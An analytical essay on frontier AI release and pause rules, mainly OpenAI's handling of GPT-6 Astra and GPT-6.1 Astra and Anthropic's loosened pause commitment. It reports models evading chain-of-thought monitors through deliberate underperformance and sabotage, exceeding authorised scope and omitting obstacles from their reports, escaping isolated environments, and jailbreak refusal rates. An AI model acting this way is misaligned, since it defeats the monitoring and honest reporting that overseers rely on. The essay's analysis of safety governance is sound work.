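OpenAI adopted a rule with most of these parts in August 2026, for training and testing its strongest models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, automated monitors look for behaviour such as data theft or attempts to get around safeguards, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the concern looks like a violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within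 another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This is a good default, because nobody has to prove that the model is dangerous before stopping it.

The two periods add up to an hour, in which an agent that acts every ten seconds would take 360 actions. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that by November OpenAI had built a central control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. Almost all of the hour is therefore spent noticing the problem and deciding what to do, so a faster control would save very little time. The rule is also less strict than it first appears, because the alert deadline is only an aim.

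### Conditions before, during and after a release

A condition before release holds the model back until a requirement is met, such as passing a test. An access limit controls who may use the model, or which of its abilities they may use. A withdrawal trigger narrows or ends a release that has already begun.

Access limits reduce the number of people who could do harm, and they let the company learn from real use before it goes further. How much it learns depends on the size of the first group. Suppose the agent does something destructive in one task in 10,000. A trial of 500 tasks would probably miss the fault, while a trial of 50,000 would almost certainly reveal it:

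1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰ = 5%

1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 99%

Even a large trial reveals little about misuse if the company chose the users because it trusted them. Vetted businesses rarely try to build fake banking sites, so a month with little misuse among them is poor evidence of how the public would use the model.

A withdrawal trigger takes effect only after the event it measures has happened. That may be tolerable for fake websites, each of which causes a limited loss, but a trigger that waits for a biological attack comes too late to prevent it. For such a severe harm, the company has to act on an earlier sign, as in the coding agent's register, where the agent goes offline whenever its biology filter stops running. The company also needs a fallback for customers. If it has already shut down the previous version, withdrawing the new one may leave them with nothing to use, so managers will look for reasons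 not to withdraw it.

### How OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's framework, in *Path to Astra* (2026). It released the model two days later with its *Safety overview* (2026). But at the end of the month, OpenAI withheld the next version, CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

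| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Criminals could use it to attack well-protected systems, or the model could take harmful actions that nobody authorised | It could go beyond what its user authorised and give a poor account of its work |
| Evidence | Automated and expert tests of its abilities and safeguards, with many results published | No figures in the statement to the press |
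| Condition | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | An "extremely high bar" for safety and alignment |
| Decision | Release, with the most advanced cyber features limited to a small group of testers | Withhold from the public |
| Decision-maker | Not named in either post | Not named; Saachi Jain, head of safety systems, explained the decision |
| Not disclosed | How much risk counts as sufficiently minimised, and what evidence would widen or end access | The pass mark, the scores, and what would have to change before release |

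There was strong evidence that Astra was dangerous. It got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it succeeded against both.

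The evidence about the safeguards is harder to interpret. On a set of prompts designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but 8.5% still got past the refusals. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance, someone who tried 20 times would probably succeed at least once:

1 − 0.915²⁰ = 83%

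OpenAI has other protections, including classifiers and stricter limits on accounts it considers risky, so the real chance of a successful attack should be lower. Neither post gives the chance of success against all the protections combined, which is the figure an approver would most want.

To test whether Astra would misbehave on its own, OpenAI gave it very hard tasks in which attacking the security systems around the test was a tempting shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried the shortcut in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. The text of *Path to Astra* doesn't give the number of tests. By the rule of three, no failures in 100 tests would still allow a true rate of up to 3%. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It also clarified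 how the shortcut test related to Astra's training, which affects how much weight the result deserves, because a model can learn to avoid one familiar shortcut and still take another.

On 1 September OpenAI wrote that it believed the safeguards were sufficient for release, while its testers were still carrying out a new wave of attacks on them. Two days later it reported that new rounds of this testing were done. The conclusion may well have been right, but OpenAI had not published a pass mark beforehand, so readers can't tell whether the last tests could have changed the decision.

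OpenAI deserves credit for publishing a serious weakness on the day of release. It monitors models partly by reading their *chain of thought*, the reasoning they write out before answering. Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling this text and less likely to include incriminating details in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being caught, and it sometimes got sabotage past them. Two days earlier, OpenAI had described rapid detection as the second layer of defence against a misaligned model, but that layer had become less reliable in the company's most capable release.

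OpenAI answers that Astra mostly did this when told to, and that overall it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety restrictions in tests. This is a reasonable argument for release, but it makes the decision depend more on the alignment tests. One weakness of these tests, which OpenAI acknowledges in the system card, is that a model may recognise that it is being tested.

The access limits were the clearest part of the decision. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the standard version refuses advanced cyber tasks, including writing code that shows a flaw can be exploited. A small group of testers got those abilities first, and a programme called Daybreak Blue was to extend them to more defenders of computer systems. OpenAI wants such models to help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that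 the company also admitted the limits would block some legitimate security work. A limit that leaves flaws unrepaired reduces safety as well as sales, so OpenAI should have explained what evidence would justify relaxing it.

Astra's monitors can also stop a single task that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action, while a task run through the programming interface stops. But neither post gives a level of misuse at which OpenAI would withdraw the model from everyone.

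The posts also do not identify who accepted the remaining risk or state whether the advisory group set up under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* agreed with the decision.

In a rarer case, OpenAI refused to release a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and gave a reason. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope or on how it told users about the work it had done. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness". An agent that gives up at every obstacle rarely exceeds its authority, but also finishes little. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, and this gain could have hidden its shortcomings if OpenAI had averaged its scores into one number.

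Exceeding authority and failing to report it are also worse in combination. In a hypothetical example, an agent exceeds its authority in 2% of a million tasks, or 20,000 times. If it fails to report this one time in ten, users miss 2,000 cases. If it fails to report it half the time, they miss 10,000, even though the agent exceeds its authority no more often.

OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. That problem is close to one of the two reasons for withholding GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have applied the same standard to both models, if the newer one reported its work better than GPT-6.1 did, or it may have relaxed the standard. Outsiders can't tell which without a pass mark.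 thezvi adds that matching an older model's scores means losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenges to grow.

A published pass mark would not have settled everything, because a model's test results can differ from its behavior in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about how they will be graded. Contrary to what one might expect, these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in practice. A company can therefore use such a test to compare two versions of a model, but if it sets a limit of, say, 2%, it should check the rate again once people are using the model.

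### Why a check at public release comes too late

OpenAI's post of 18 November describes three stages, with a safety review before a model moves to the next, because the danger changes as the model gets access to more systems and people. In the research stage, frontier models train without a live internet connection, in several layers of isolation. In internal deployment, employees can connect a model to the wider internet, Slack, code and company infrastructure. IT之家 reports that OpenAI then relies more on alignment, system-level protection and real-time monitoring, particularly to prevent leaks of sensitive data. In external deployment, the model is also exposed to outsiders who want to misuse it, and any fault repeats across far more conversations.

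A company that reviews a model only before public release does not guard against harm at earlier stages. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR warns that a model in internal use could sabotage AI research or copy its own weights, the numbers that make it work, to outside computers. Tests just before public release would be too late to prevent this. METR compares AI development with research on dangerous pathogens, where laboratories need strong security long before they have a product to sell. It also objects that companies that develop models in secret expose the public to risks without its knowledge or consent.

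Events in 2026 supported the warning. In July, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. On 20 September, a research model got past its network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. A review of the finished model could not have prevented the September escape, because the model was still in training.

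OpenAI has also set conditions on the earlier steps of training and internal use. It held back a large training run for a future version of Astra until new safety and security requirements were in place, and restarted it on 28 August. Before employees could use Astra models widely as coding agents, the models had to pass alignment tests and then go through a period of restricted use.

Cost is another reason to decide early. Campos and colleagues recommend doing risk management work before the final training run, to keep the burden small. By the last review, the company has already paid for the training, so refusing to release the model is most expensive then.

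Early reviews have little evidence to draw on, since nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. OpenAI dealt with a similar lack of certainty about Astra by acting before it had confirmed the danger. On 7 August it determined that the model might have Critical cyber capabilities, and it extended its strictest monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. It confirmed the classification on 1 September. If it had waited for confirmation, the work could have continued under weaker controls for another 25 days. An early condition should therefore take effect when the company can't rule a danger out, even though some precautions will turn out to have been unnecessary. OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers, on top of the delays.

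### Should a company fix a no-go rule in advance?

A company can decide before it trains a model what would make it stop, or it can judge each case when it arises. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* favoured deciding beforehand, and described companies setting risk thresholds with matching safeguards and being prepared to pause if those safeguards are not in place. OpenAI had a fairly firm rule of this kind when GPT-4o was its newest model. If a new model scored above "Medium" risk, the company would not release it until safeguards had brought the score back down. OpenAI's current test, whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, leaves more to judgment.

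Under Anthropic's original policy, the company would pause if a model reached a capability threshold before the stricter safeguards were in place. The February 2026 version dropped this commitment. Many people had understood it as unconditional, but GovAI points to a footnote in the original policy that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". From the second version on, the company could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protection.

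Anthropic's main argument for the change is that if it stopped alone, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Whether this would make the world more dangerous depends on how much the other companies change. Suppose a careful company adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe and a careless rival adds two, for a total of about three. If the careful company stops and the rival doesn't change, the total falls to two. The total rises above three only if the rival's share grows by more than one point, for instance because it takes over the careful company's customers and neglects safety to serve them. That could happen, but the careful company can't easily measure the effect and has a financial reason to believe in it.

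Anthropic gives two further reasons. First, its thresholds turned out to be ambiguous, because models came close to them and tests couldn't show whether they had crossed. For example, models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so there is no longer a strong argument that the risk is low, but the results don't prove that it is high. Second, some of the strictest safeguards may be impossible for one company to put in place. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable attackers was "currently not possible". A rule that required such security would amount to an indefinite halt.

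The second of these reasons is better than the first. When Anthropic couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it put the safeguards in place anyway, so the rule still worked inside the company. The ambiguity did weaken the case for asking governments and competitors to act. But the old rule also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since the declaration could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, and this incentive could distort the assessment the rule depended on.

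According to GovAI, Anthropic still commits to keeping at least its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. It will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same. It will adopt the stronger measures it recommends for the whole industry only if others do so, or if it has a clear lead. The company also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress, but it doesn't treat those goals as binding. GovAI finds it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet even its remaining unconditional commitments.

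Critics reply that a rule that gives way under pressure doesn't bind anyone. A promise to stop adds little when a company would lose little by stopping, because it might have stopped anyway. The promise matters when a rival is about to take the lead, which is when Anthropic's policy now lets it continue. Some people also say they relied on the earlier promise and have less reason to trust the new ones. GovAI shares part of this concern, and worries that other companies will weaken their own policies without adding Anthropic's transparency measures. On balance, it still prefers an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept, partly because it had always doubted that Anthropic would pause.

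Anthropic's own review contains some of the best evidence for firm rules. The company concluded that the old policy pushed it to build stronger safeguards, including its biological weapons classifiers, because staff had to treat them as requirements for launching a model. It hopes public goals will have the same effect. Missing a goal would be embarrassing but wouldn't delay a launch, so engineers with a deadline may well give it less attention than they would a requirement.

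Companies sometimes stop without a published pass mark or a firm promise, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision had nothing to do with any safety incident. But both companies chose when to delay and for how long, so these cases don't show what either would do if stopping meant losing its position for a year.

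The argument from competition is much weaker for faults that a company can measure and repair. A company can set a limit in advance on how often an agent may exceed its authority, and expect to lose weeks or months while engineers fix an agent that goes over it. Anthropic's reasoning applies best to safeguards that might take years or need a government's help. A company could therefore keep a strict no-go rule for repairable faults and make exceptions difficult for the rest. For example, it could require a board vote and a published explanation before launch, and give each exception an end date.

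Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argue in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that independent bodies should help set the thresholds, with a margin of safety, and that a company's response plan has to include refusing release. They note that food and drug makers aren't the sole judges of their own products' safety. They cite Google as an example of a company judging its own model. Google reported in 2025 that a model had passed an early warning level, but it had chosen the threshold itself and would also decide whether a model had crossed it and what to do next.

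A rule that covered every developer would largely answer the argument from competition. OpenAI's leaders have proposed shared standards that would require companies to show they have adequate safeguards before their models pass each capability threshold. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the aim is partly to keep careful developers from losing ground. The proposal includes *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations, so lower is better.

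As a release condition, the proposal is still incomplete. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code. The company has also left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. Under such a standard, a developer that stopped at a threshold couldn't confirm that its rivals had stopped too.
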